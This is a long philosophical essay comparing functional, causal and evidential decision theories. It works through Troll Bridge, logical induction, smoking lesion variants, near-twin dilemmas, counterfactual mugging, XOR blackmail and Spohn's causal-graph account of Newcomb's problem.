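A graph of the kind FDT uses could handle Troll Bridge easily. We would draw an arrow from the consistency of PA to what the agent can prove, and another from there to its act. Setting the act, or the output of the agent's algorithm, would then leave the consistency of PA unchanged. If the agent gave consistency a probability *c*, crossing in the first version would be worth 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*), so it would cross if *c* was above 0.5. This is the sensible way to decide, but we still need to explain why the arrow runs from consistency to the act and not the other way.

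We can use timing and experiments to work out which way a physical causal arrow points. A cause normally comes before its effect, and an experimenter can change one variable and see whether the other changes too. Neither method helps with mathematical facts, because they have no dates and nobody can change them.

Logical implication doesn't help either, because any two theorems imply each other. PA proves that 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and that 1331 = 11 × 11 × 11, so it also proves that each implies the other, although they are unrelated. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10, and also that if it gets 10, it took the 10. We read the first as a claim about what the act would bring about only because we already know that taking the 10 is what the agent chooses.

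If one program uses another, we might infer that its output depends on the other's. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The opponent's program refers to the agent's, so it seems right to draw an arrow from the agent's output to the opponent's choice, with a second arrow from the random process that decides between copying and reversing. But they point out that other programs, such as an imperfect model that somebody built from scratch, may be correlated with the agent's without referring to it. A satisfactory theory would have to say how the output of each such program changes when we suppose that the agent's algorithm returned something else.

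The way programs use one another also doesn't always give a single direction. If the agent and the predictor can read each other's programs, each program refers to the other. Two programs can also return the same answer by different methods, so that neither uses the other. For example, one program might check whether the sum of two numbers is even by adding them, while another looks only at their last digits.

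Yudkowsky chose the direction of the arrow between Andy's computation and the forecast by asking what would happen if someone changed one or the other. People can tamper with a forecast or change which program Andy runs before the predictor looks at it. These physical changes give a direction to the physical relation between Andy and the predictor, but they don't show which way an arrow between two mathematical facts should run. This may be less of a problem where every relevant computation happens in some machine, but then much of the arrow's direction comes from ordinary causation.

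### What logical induction adds

The trouble might come from treating mathematical facts as either proved or unknown, in which case an agent with sensible probabilities for unproved claims would do better. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published one, called logical induction.

A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in tickets, each of which pays $1 if a particular statement turns out to be true. The program sets the prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the digits of pi look random to every such trader, a ticket on a particular distant digit being 7 will trade at about 10 cents until someone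 has time to calculate the digit. As proofs come in, the prices of proved statements approach $1 and those of refuted statements approach zero.

This accounts well for the probabilities that Yudkowsky stipulated for the observer of the two calculators. It also lets an agent learn from experience how the outputs of different programs are correlated, without proving anything about them. The agent could then estimate the payoff of each act, conditional on taking it, and choose the act with the highest estimate.

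But the market's prices can stay wrong about acts that the agent never takes, because a bet on what will happen if the agent takes the 10 is called off if it takes the 5. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader who exploits this by betting that taking the 10 will go badly. The bet makes the agent avoid the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same thing in the next round. This is the same problem as the spurious proof, except that the agent is misled by a price instead of a theorem. The agent's probabilities still meet the guarantee of logical induction, which applies to bets that get settled.

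The usual remedy is exploration. The agent takes each act at random in a small fraction of rounds, so that bets on every act sometimes pay out. When it considers taking the $10 note, it can then rely on what happened when earlier versions of itself took the note at random. This deals with the five-and-ten problem, because exploring agents learn that the $10 note is worth $10. In a version of Troll Bridge where the troll also punishes exploration, exploring only postpones the problem. Demski argues that an agent could cross safely for many rounds, collecting 10 each time, until it found the Löbian proof and stopped crossing.

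What the agent learns depends on whether the predictor can foresee its exploration. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times, usually takes one box and explores in 1% of rounds. If the predictor forecasts only the agent's usual choice, box B is full even when the agent explores by taking both boxes. The agent finds that this pays $1,001,000 and learns to take both. From then on, box B is empty, and when the agent explores by taking one box, it gets nothing, which seems to confirm that taking both is better. If the predictor can also foresee the exploration, perhaps because the agent's "random" numbers come from a program that the predictor can run, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so the agent learns to take one.

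## Decision problems whose answer depends on where the line is drawn

Newcomb's problem is usually stated without specifying whether the predictor can foresee an exploring agent's random choices, and other decision problems leave out similar details. An agent who follows FDT can't solve these problems until she knows which facts follow from her algorithm's output, and people who agree on all the physical facts of a problem can still disagree about that.

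### A lesion that computes the choice

In the standard smoking lesion problem, a follower of FDT smokes because the lesion doesn't predict anything. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, the cancer is "not evaluating the agent's future decisions". But suppose the lesion does evaluate them. It is a lump of nerve tissue that happens to have the same connections as the part of the agent's brain that weighs such decisions. Some time before she decides, the tissue goes through the same steps as her deliberation will. If it ends in the state that corresponds to "smoke", it releases a chemical that causes cancer years later. Its final state matches her choice 99% of the time, and smoking itself is still harmless.

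A doctor's records could look the same in both versions, with cancer in 99% of smokers and 1% of everyone else. But in the new version, FDT's graph has an extra arrow from the output of the agent's function to the tissue's final state, and so to the cancer. If *p* is the chance of cancer in the standard version, the values are:

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer is independent of the choice | (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 |
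| The tissue runs the agent's function | $11,000 | $990,000 |

A follower of FDT therefore smokes in the standard version and refrains in the new one. A follower of CDT smokes in both, and a follower of EDT who doesn't use the tickle defence refrains in both.

An agent may not know which version she is in. Refraining gains her $979,000 if the tissue runs her function and costs her $1,000 if it doesn't, so under FDT she should refrain if she gives the first possibility a probability above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. Under FDT she should therefore smoke only if she is almost certain that nothing in the lesion resembles her reasoning. In the standard story she is told this, but a real patient would find it hard to be that sure.

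An experimenter could distinguish the two versions by offering half the patients a large sum not to smoke, making the offer before the tissue has run. In the standard version, the offer persuades people not to smoke, but just as many of them get cancer. In the new version, the tissue also responds to the offer, so cancer becomes rarer, even among patients who are later forced to smoke. The experiment would therefore show whether the tissue responds to reasons as the agent does. A causal theorist could accept this result and still smoke, because the tissue has finished running by the time the patient decides.

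*Defending Functional Decision Theory* discusses a related case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which a physical process gradually comes to resemble a predictor. According to the defence, all that matters is whether the process computes the same function as the person choosing, regardless of method. The tissue passes this test, so the verdict is clear, though it means giving up a harmless pleasure because of how the tissue happens to be wired.

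*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), a post sympathetic to FDT that tries to turn the theory into a procedure, leaves open whether an agent with reasonable beliefs could ever face even the standard smoking lesion problem. It also doesn't settle whether EDT recommends smoking, which may depend on which part of her algorithm the agent identifies with. The tickle defence applies if she identifies only with the part that deliberates, because her craving is then something she observes. It may not apply if she counts the craving as part of herself.

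### Twins who reason almost alike

In Yudkowsky and Soares's Twin Prisoners' Dilemma, the twins reason in exactly the same way. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the other player may run only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, and an FDT agent still cooperates. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that an FDT agent would defect if the other player's algorithm were only an approximation of its own.

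The argument starts from the fact that nobody can follow FDT perfectly, because the calculations would take too long. A real agent uses shortcuts, such as estimating expected values from random samples or planning by rules of thumb. Her twin may accept the same theory but use slightly different shortcuts, such as taking 1,001 samples where she takes 1,000. The two programs then compute different functions, so each needs its own node in the graph. The post draws an arrow from the ideal theory to each program but none between the programs.

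Some invented figures show what this does to the choice. Suppose each program returns the ideal theory's answer 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and the agent starts with even odds on what the ideal theory recommends. If she sets the output of her own program, she cuts the arrow that runs into it, and her twin's chance of cooperating stays at 50%. If she treats her output as evidence instead, her cooperating raises that chance to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and her defecting lowers it to 18%. She might also set the ideal theory's answer, which affects both programs. With the usual prizes, the expected payoffs are:

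| What the agent does in her model | "Cooperate" | "Defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Sets her own program's output | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Treats her output as evidence | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| Sets the ideal theory's answer | $900,100 | $100,900 |

The post reads FDT in the first way, so FDT's followers defect. It compares them to followers of CDT who cooperate with a perfect physical copy because they regard it as literally themselves, but who would stop cooperating if somebody painted the two rooms different colours.

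One reply is that the twins might be running the same program. The post argues that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, so the chance of this is too small to matter. Whether it is too small depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs above, cooperating gains $999,000 if the programs are the same and costs $1,000 if they aren't, so it is worthwhile if the chance is over 0.1%. In a dilemma that pays $2 each for cooperating, $1 each for defecting, and $3 to a lone defector and $0 to the other player, the chance would have to be over 50%. The post's argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary stakes than for the textbook ones.

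Another reply is that both twins can probably follow the ideal theory in a problem this simple, and need their shortcuts only for harder ones. The post objects that the twins would have to agree exactly on which problems count as simple, because it treats each node as a complete table of what a program would do in every situation, so one different entry makes a different node. FDT's formula uses a separate variable for each input, so differences elsewhere in the table no longer matter. But if we shrink the table to a single entry, all that remains of the function is the answer "cooperate", and anything that returns this answer would compute the same function, including a program that cooperates with everyone. The right size is somewhere between the whole table, which leaves the agent with hardly any twins, and a single entry, which gives it far too many. I don't see how to find it from FDT's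 definition.

The twins could also agree on a standard way to approximate the theory. According to the post, this probably wouldn't work if one twin had more time or computing power, because she would have to make worse decisions to match the other.

A more interesting suggestion is that the agent, knowing that both twin programs are trying to follow the ideal theory, should act as if she were setting the theory's answer. The post argues that both twins would then defect, because each would expect the other to reason this way and cooperate, and so would see a chance to defect unnoticed. It isn't obvious that the reasoning should stop there, because the twins also share the thought of defecting unnoticed. But nobody has worked out formally what an agent actually sets when she acts as if she were setting the ideal theory's answer.

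One reader replied that the post takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. The reader argued that people add these nodes to get a practical model of what happens when they decide, and that different agents may reasonably use different nodes, so an agent can use one node for both twins whenever that gives better predictions. But a node used this way records a correlation that the agent finds useful, and an EDT agent could use the same correlation without drawing any arrow.

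The post argues for a version of FDT that uses conditional probabilities instead of interventions, as in the second row of the table. It says this version can also fail if the agents reason too poorly to notice how similar they are, or if they developed from such different starting rules that their choices are hardly correlated. It concludes only that someone who wants reliable cooperation between similar agents should prefer this version to the one that uses interventions.

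No experiment on the twins would settle which row to use. If both read a convincing new argument about the ideal theory, both outputs will change, whereas a fault introduced into one program will change only that program's output. People can accept both results and still disagree about which change is more like making a decision.

The same question arises in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor models the agent's program, including its shortcuts, the forecast follows from that program, and the agent should take one box. The post suggests that an FDT agent might take both boxes if the predictor is merely a good psychologist.

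### A father's choice as an effect of one's own

Schwarz describes a man who wonders whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having children.

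*Defending Functional Decision Theory* adds figures to the problem. Life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the man, life with children is worth $100,000, and never existing is worth nothing. His father's choice matches the output of the man's decision function 99% of the time.

| | Have children | Remain childless |
|---|---|---|
| Father's choice follows from the man's function | $99,000 | $10,000 |
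| Father's choice is a settled fact | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

An FDT agent uses the first row and lives miserably, while a CDT agent uses the second and lives well. (The post puts the difference at $990,000, but by its own figures it is $901,000.) The problem resembles the transparent Newcomb problem, with the man's existence in place of the visible million. FDT recommends having children only if there is an arrow from the man's function to his father's choice and the man sets aside the fact that he exists.

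The post objects that this comparison is unfair, because the father's choice depends on the son's function only if the son follows FDT. If the father had followed CDT, a son who followed FDT would remain childless and be happy. The post therefore proposes a version in which the father used whatever procedure the son uses. In that version, followers of CDT would almost never be born, and followers of FDT would at least exist.

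A reader answered that the son already exists, so he gains nothing from this unless he cares about how many possible versions of him exist. The reply was that his procedure runs first in his father, and runs again in him only if it returned "have children" the first time. This explains why someone choosing a procedure for a whole family might choose FDT, but it is less persuasive as advice to a man who already exists and will be miserable if he follows it.

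Commenters on Schwarz's post asked why the father had children. He would have been miserable too, so his reason must have been that his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the family. One commenter pointed out that the first man in the line had no such reason, so he should have remained childless, and there would be no family. Another argued that the father's situation must have differed from the son's, and that any difference would break the link between their choices. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice.

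FDT's recommendation depends on this wording. If every man in the family knows how many of its generations have followed FDT, each one's function receives a different input, so nobody's output is the same as his father's and everyone should remain childless. If none of them knows, they may all receive the same input, and FDT recommends that they all have children. The same thing happens with the predictor who keeps a record of past games.

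The dependence would also have to be strong. Suppose the father's choice follows the man's function with probability *d*, and otherwise the father had a 50% chance of having children. Having children is then better under FDT only if *d* is above about 82%, whereas in Newcomb's problem 0.1% was enough. Few people's fathers had children because of a decision theory, so FDT would rarely give this advice to a real person.

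Another comment describes a case where an agent needs to count some copies of itself and not others. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and the controls obey the majority. If two have failed, the remaining one should land at the nearest airport. An autopilot that followed CDT would reason that the other two normally outvote it, so its own command matters only if something has gone wrong. All three would therefore always divert, and no flight would reach its destination. An autopilot that followed FDT would suppose that all three commands change together. But the commenter worried that it would also suppose that the commands from a moment ago had been different, which would contradict its instrument readings, and that the plane would crash.

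Schwarz found the case for CDT perplexing, at least in a version with three human pilots. He also saw why FDT might do worse. If the right act has to fit the actual situation closely, choosing it by imagining a different past is risky. A defender of FDT can answer that the instrument readings change from moment to moment, so each command is the output for a new input. This answer helps only if the outputs for slightly different readings don't depend on one another, which is doubtful for a program that applies one rule to all of them.

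### A coin toss and a digit of pi

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

Being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. Followers of CDT and EDT take the result into account and refuse, although they would have committed to paying if they could have done so before the toss. A follower of FDT pays because she chooses her function's output for the input "tails" by its expected value before the toss.

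Now suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An even digit counts as heads and an odd digit as tails. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit gives each possibility a 50% chance, so being someone who pays is again worth $4,950. Then she calculates it and finds that it is odd. Unlike the coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently.

Let *h* be the probability of heads from whatever standpoint she uses. Paying is worth

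*h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100,

which is positive if *h* is above about 1%. From the standpoint before the calculation, *h* is 0.5 and she should pay. From the standpoint after it, *h* is 0 and she should refuse.

The best argument for paying is based on a long series of games. If the predictor uses a different digit each time, people who always pay will average about $4,950 a game, and people who refuse will get nothing. This argument depends on the predictor choosing the digits fairly, which is harder to check than whether a coin toss is fair. A predictor with a fast enough computer could have calculated the digits before making the offer and picked only odd ones. So even an agent who can't predict the digits needs to know how the predictor chose them.

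It is also unclear how much mathematical knowledge the agent should set aside. An agent who calculated the digit instantly may never have given it a 50% chance, so two agents who now know the same things could act differently because one took longer to calculate the digit. A predictor might also ask for $100 and claim that it would have given her $10,000 if 6288 + 1048 had been 7337. Nobody should pay, even though everyone was once too young to know the sum.

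An agent who pays for the coin and refuses for the digit could avoid these difficulties, but she relies on a distinction that determinism also blurs. In a cellular automaton much larger than the ring of twelve cells, the "coin" could be the value of one cell a thousand ticks from now. An agent who knows the rule but not the first row is uncertain about that value in the way she would be about a coin toss, so for her the cell is a physical coin. For an agent who knows both, the same cell is a logical coin, since its value follows from what she knows and she is uncertain only because she hasn't done the calculation.

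The predictor also has a practical problem. If the digit is even, she has to find out what the agent would do on learning that it was odd. If she runs a simulation and tells the simulated agent that the digit is odd, an agent who checks will calculate that it is even and realise that she is in a simulation. The agent can then pay there and refuse in real life, collecting the $10,000 without risking her own $100. To prevent this, the predictor has to interfere with the simulated agent's calculation, and then the simulation no longer runs the agent's function. If the agent relies on a pocket calculator, however, the predictor only has to simulate a calculator with a false display. Whether the predictor can deceive the simulated agent without changing the agent's function therefore depends on whether the calculation takes place inside or outside the agent.

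*Operationalizing FDT* draws the line between the coin and the digit. Its followers never update on observations, so they pay when the coin lands tails. They don't pay in the digit version unless they have separately adopted a policy of setting aside what they learn by calculation.

### Forgetting what follows from the choice

The reason lies in how the post constructs its hypotheticals, which it illustrates with Parfit's hitchhiker. The agent is already in the city when she decides whether to pay, so she has already observed a consequence of her algorithm's output. This can't happen to an agent who follows CDT, because the effects of her act are still in the future when she decides.

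The post gives roughly this procedure:

1. Guess which arrows connect the relevant facts, including the logical ones.
2. Check whether one's own probabilities satisfy the Markov condition for that graph, and revise the graph if they don't.
3. To consider an output, forget any observations of facts that follow from it, cut the arrows leading into it, and then condition on it.

In the hitchhiker case, the agent forgets that she is in the city, so when she considers refusing, she imagines dying in the desert, and she decides to pay. The digit of pi doesn't follow from her output, so this step doesn't make her forget it.

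The check in the second step is hard to do when the agent already knows the facts. If two facts are certain, learning one can't change the probability of the other. The post suggests going back to an earlier state of belief, perhaps the earlier prices of a logical inductor. But the agent would have to forget the value of a fact without forgetting how it bears on other facts, and the post gives no specific method for this.

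The post's alternative is to compare proofs. Two facts would count as dependent if proving them together took less work than proving them separately. An advantage of this test is that it works even for facts the agent knows. A commenter pointed out that a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove, so the test seems to miss cases where one fact makes the other less likely. Also, neither test always determines which way an arrow points. The post acknowledges this and expresses the hope that graphs of real situations will be rich enough to settle it.

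The post is also undecided about cutting the arrows. An agent who forgets what follows from her output but leaves the incoming arrows intact will still pay the driver. She will probably also cooperate with a near-twin, because her output is evidence about the theory that both of them approximate. But suppose she finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies. If she leaves the arrows intact, she will burn the money because doing so is evidence that she will live, whereas if she cuts them, she will keep it. The post suggests that one might reject the example, since it is hard to see how she could prove this unless burning money really were connected with dying.

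### Counting the copies twice

Logical arrows let an agent treat what all her copies do as an effect of her decision. If she also adjusts her beliefs for how many copies there might be, she can count the copies twice.

The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers toss a fair coin and put a woman to sleep. They wake her once if it landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, she can't tell which waking it is. Suppose she can accept a bet at each waking that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads.

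On one popular view, the self-indication assumption, she should give more weight to possibilities that contain more wakings like this one. Tails involves twice as many wakings as heads, so its probability is 2/3. If she follows FDT, she also reasons that the same function decides at every waking, so if she accepts the bet and the coin landed tails, she wins twice. She values accepting at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, so she accepts.

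This is a mistake, because accepting costs her an average of 50 cents per experiment. She is equally likely to win $2 on tails or lose $3 on heads. She should risk no more than $2 to win $1 at each waking, but her calculation allows up to $4 because it counts the extra tails waking twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the amount she expects to win if it is tails. EDT has the same problem, because accepting at one waking is evidence of accepting at the other.

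She could instead follow CDT and credit each decision only with its own bet. Accepting is then worth 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3, which is negative, so she declines. The post rejects this way out because of cases like the following. Somebody simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. She receives $1,000 if at least two of the copies press a green button, and loses $1 for each copy that presses it. If they all press it, she gains $997. Under CDT, pressing helps only if exactly one of the other two copies presses, which can't happen when they all do the same thing. Otherwise it costs $1, so nobody presses. (One commenter noted that if the copies can randomise, pressing with the best probability is also stable under CDT, though never pressing remains stable too.)

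The post therefore keeps the logical arrows and gives up updating. The agent never changes her probabilities in response to an observation, but chooses an action for each observation she might make. The copies now enter the calculation only once. Sleeping Beauty leaves the probability of tails at 1/2, values the bet at 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50, and declines it.

### In the head or on a calculator

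An agent who never changed her mind about anything couldn't reason, so in the post she can update, at least to some extent, on logical arguments. She can learn that a digit of pi is odd by working it out. But if she reads the digit off a calculator, she has observed a physical object, and she isn't supposed to update on observations.

In everyday cases this makes little difference. She can adopt the policy of acting as if the calculator's display is correct, and she will then behave like someone who believes it. In the counterfactual mugging, it changes the answer. If she worked out the digit in her head, she knows it couldn't have been even and refuses to pay. If she used a calculator, she still treats even and odd as equally likely when choosing her policy, so she pays $100. The post calls the boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and says there may be no better way.

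The line is arbitrary partly because people calculate in many ways between these two, such as doing long multiplication on paper, counting on their fingers, or looking up an answer they worked out last year.

There is a reason for treating some calculators differently, though, which a larger example brings out. Suppose that the agent has 100 copies, including herself. Each has a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculators fail independently. Hers displays "odd", and she can bet that the digit is odd, winning $1 if she is right. If the digit is odd, about 99 copies see "odd" and face the same choice. If it is even, only about one does. Judged from the start, when odd and even were equally likely, the bet is worth taking if she risks less than $99. But if she first updates to 99% and then credits her decision with every copy's bet, she values it at

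0.99 × 99 × $1 − 0.01 × 1 × (the amount at risk),

and she will risk up to $9,801. She has counted the copies twice again.

Now suppose the copies work out the digit in their heads, by the same deterministic steps, and this method is also right 99% of the time. Either all 100 copies conclude "odd" or none of them does. If the agent updates to 99% and treats her decision as determining all 100 bets, the 100 appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels. She risks no more than $99, as she should.

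The difference depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes, not on where the calculation happens. The agent could update on the answers of a hundred calculators with the same design fault as safely as on the shared mental steps. If the copies did mental arithmetic while tired, and each made random mistakes, updating on their own answers would lead them to bet too much. Drawing the boundary according to whether mistakes are shared would make it less arbitrary. But mistakes can be shared to any degree, and the agent would have to know how her copies reached their answers to find out how far they share her mistakes.

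## Decision rules that try to do without the distinction

An agent who follows FDT must work out which facts would change with her algorithm's output, and nobody has a general method for doing this. Several philosophers and researchers have therefore looked for rules that recommend one-boxing, and preferably cooperation with a twin, without requiring the agent to identify logical dependence as a separate relation.

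### Treating a policy as evidence

A decision rule can avoid drawing causal arrows by conditioning instead of intervening. Updateless EDT, one of the six theories that MacDermott and colleagues compare, does this. Someone who follows it sets aside what she has just seen, asks how well people with each policy do on average, and adopts the policy with the best average.

She takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact twin. She also cooperates with a near-twin if their policies correlate closely enough, whereas an FDT agent who sets only her own program's output would defect.

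She needs only observed correlations, not a logical graph, but policies are harder to observe than acts. A policy includes what someone would do in situations they never face, and people who would take both boxes if they saw a million rarely see it. To record their policies, an observer would have to read their programs or test them in many situations.

The smoking lesion is the standard objection to any rule that conditions on the act. Eells replies with the tickle defence, which holds that the lesion can affect a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, which she can notice. Suppose she feels a craving that only people with the lesion have, so she knows that her chance of escaping cancer is 1% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and refraining is worth $10,000, so under EDT she smokes.

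An updateless agent can't use this defence as it stands, because she doesn't condition on the craving, but she may not need it. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, which gives them the craving but doesn't affect how they respond to it. Smoking whenever one has the craving is worth 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500, while never smoking is worth $500,000. So she smokes, as Fiona does. But if the lesion also determines people's policies, so that everyone with it has the policy of smoking and nobody else does, the smoking policy is worth only $11,000 and never smoking is worth $990,000. She then refrains, contrary to FDT.

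The problem may be badly defined, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest. If an agent has just chosen her policy by calculating averages, it would be odd for a lesion to determine that policy. If her policy comes from the calculation, statistics about people who never did the calculation are poor evidence about her. But an agent who discounts the statistics for that reason is judging why policies and lesions are correlated, and an evidential theory was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

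In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without saying what they are measuring. He proposes imagining a single theory enforced across a whole population, perhaps through education, and comparing the results. If smoking is harmless, enforcing a theory that makes everyone refrain deprives them of a pleasure without changing their lesions.

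In Newcomb's problem, the result of such a test would depend on when the enforcement happened. A one-boxing theory does better if people adopt it before the predictor studies them, and worse if they adopt it afterwards. The test is a physical intervention on people's decision theories instead of their acts, so choosing its timing raises the old dispute again. Under Sjölander's own rule, personal decision theory, an agent maximises her estimate of what her own utility would be if something set her act from outside. He shows that this rule is optimal by his standard under certain assumptions, but it still relies on physical causation.

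### The termite letter

A problem called XOR blackmail separates EDT from both CDT and FDT more clearly than the lesion does. Soares and Fallenstein devised it, and Yudkowsky and Soares supply the figures. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs and never lies finds out whether the rumour is true. She also forecasts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

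- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. Suppose that termites had a 1% chance before any letter came, and let *p* be the homeowner's probability of termites once she has read it. The three theories then give these values:

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
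| CDT | −*p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000 | −*p* × $1,000,000 |
| FDT | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |

Under EDT, she reasons that, given the letter, she must have no termites if she pays and must have them if she refuses. She therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites. A predictor can thus get money from people who follow EDT by sending them carefully designed good news.

A follower of CDT refuses because the chance of termites is *p* whatever she does. Fiona also refuses, but she sets her function's output for the input "letter" and calculates her average loss from before the letter came. If the output is "pay", she gets the letter only when there are no termites, and her average loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. If it is "refuse", she gets the letter only when there are termites, and her average loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

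Suppose there are termites, and both the follower of CDT and Fiona have refused to pay. Each is asked what would have happened if she had paid. The follower of CDT says she would still have received the letter, so she again imagines a perfect predictor failing, whereas Fiona says the letter would never have come.

Updateless EDT gives the same figures as FDT if homeowners' policies have no correlation with termites, so its followers also refuse, without using any logical arrows. They refuse because they choose from the standpoint before the letter, when even a follower of ordinary EDT would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refusing.

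MacDermott and colleagues say that, intuitively, versions of FDT and EDT that update on the letter disagree here. Their formula for the updating version of FDT doesn't clearly support this. If the agent first supposes that she pays, changes the forecast to match, and then updates on the letter, she infers that she has no termites, and she pays. To refuse, she has to update on the letter first and keep the resulting chance of termites fixed while she compares her options.

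The tickle defence seems to help an EDT follower with the letter in some cases, although Yudkowsky and Soares claim that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Suppose the predictor is slightly fallible and bases its forecast on her state of mind, which she knows exactly, though she could still act out of character. She can then infer from the letter almost for certain whether she has termites, and her choice gives her no further evidence, so she refuses. But the same self-knowledge would make her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the defence can't give her the combination of answers that updateless EDT gives.

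Updateless EDT drops logical arrows from the rule for choosing, but this moves part of the problem from the graph to the agent's probabilities. The rule still needs probabilities conditional on policies that the agent won't adopt, and these are hard to obtain if she can work out her own policy in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that conditions on the function's output, but they set it aside because nobody had defined conditional probabilities that work for false logical sentences. Schwarz points out that many philosophers accept probabilities conditional on propositions with probability zero, though accepting them doesn't settle what their values should be.

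### Adding the decision to the causal graph

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal theorist can reach one-boxing using only ordinary physical arrows. He had been a committed two-boxer for decades, but had come to think that two-boxers' usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, sounded self-pitying.

His argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and she can foresee this, so it is hard for her to form the intention honestly.

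Spohn gives the decision its own node, separate from the act. The node stands for the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. If the agent decides before midnight, arrows run from her decision to the scanner's reading and to what she does at noon. Deciding to drink then physically causes the reward, and $10,000 is worth a few bad hours. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the agent drinks at noon.

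Spohn draws Newcomb's problem the same way, with arrows from the agent's decision to her act and to the forecast. Setting the decision to "one box" changes both the act and the forecast, so CDT recommends one-boxing. If we leave the decision out of the graph, an arrow seems to run from the act back to the earlier forecast. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow" and attributes it to the decision, the common cause that the graph no longer shows.

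Eells had also given the decision a node, but in his graph some unknown earlier factor influences both the decision and the forecast, and the decision influences only the act. An agent who knows her own decision then learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she takes both boxes. The two graphs differ on whether a physical arrow runs from the decision to the forecast, and Spohn's case for one-boxing depends on that arrow. Spohn treats smoking the same way. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, an agent may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational agent should neither smoke nor want to.

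An obvious difficulty is that Newcomb's agent usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has made the forecast. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this commitment to her. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. A causal theorist can object that if deliberation settles her choice in front of the boxes, it comes too late to influence the forecast, and if it only reveals an old commitment, it is evidence about the forecast and not a cause of it.

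The arrow also doesn't reach a twin. Each twin's decision causes her own act, and if their decisions match because of something they share, such as their source code, the graph has the shape that Eells drew. By the causal rule, each twin should defect. Updateless CDT has the same limit. (Spohn has separately proposed an equilibrium concept for games that allows cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, but there the players' choices may be correlated without either causing the other.)

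Spohn replaces the logical arrow with a physical one in Newcomb's problem but keeps the distinction everywhere else. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to him, also arrives at one-boxing, but it does so by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model, and so abandons the attempt to use only physical arrows.

### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz proposes replacing FDT's impossible supposition with the agent's supposition that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in the problem she faces. This is possible because some agents do choose A, even if they don't follow FDT.

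Supposing that the agent had been the one-boxing kind when the predictor studied her seems to work well for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor would then very probably have foreseen one-boxing and filled the box. Schwarz thinks she should take both boxes, and offers the supposition only as a clearer way to state a theory like FDT. He notes that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and an earlier proposal by David Gauthier.

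Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a similar idea, which they call FDT′. An agent whose real decision function is *d* goes through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do with each, and acts as the best one would. But the predictor forecasts what *d* returns, and swapping *d* for another function *f* in the agent's head doesn't change that forecast. To make the forecast match *f*, she has to suppose that everyone who predicts *d* forecasts as though *d* behaved like *f*. She is then supposing something impossible again, because *d* doesn't behave like *f*.

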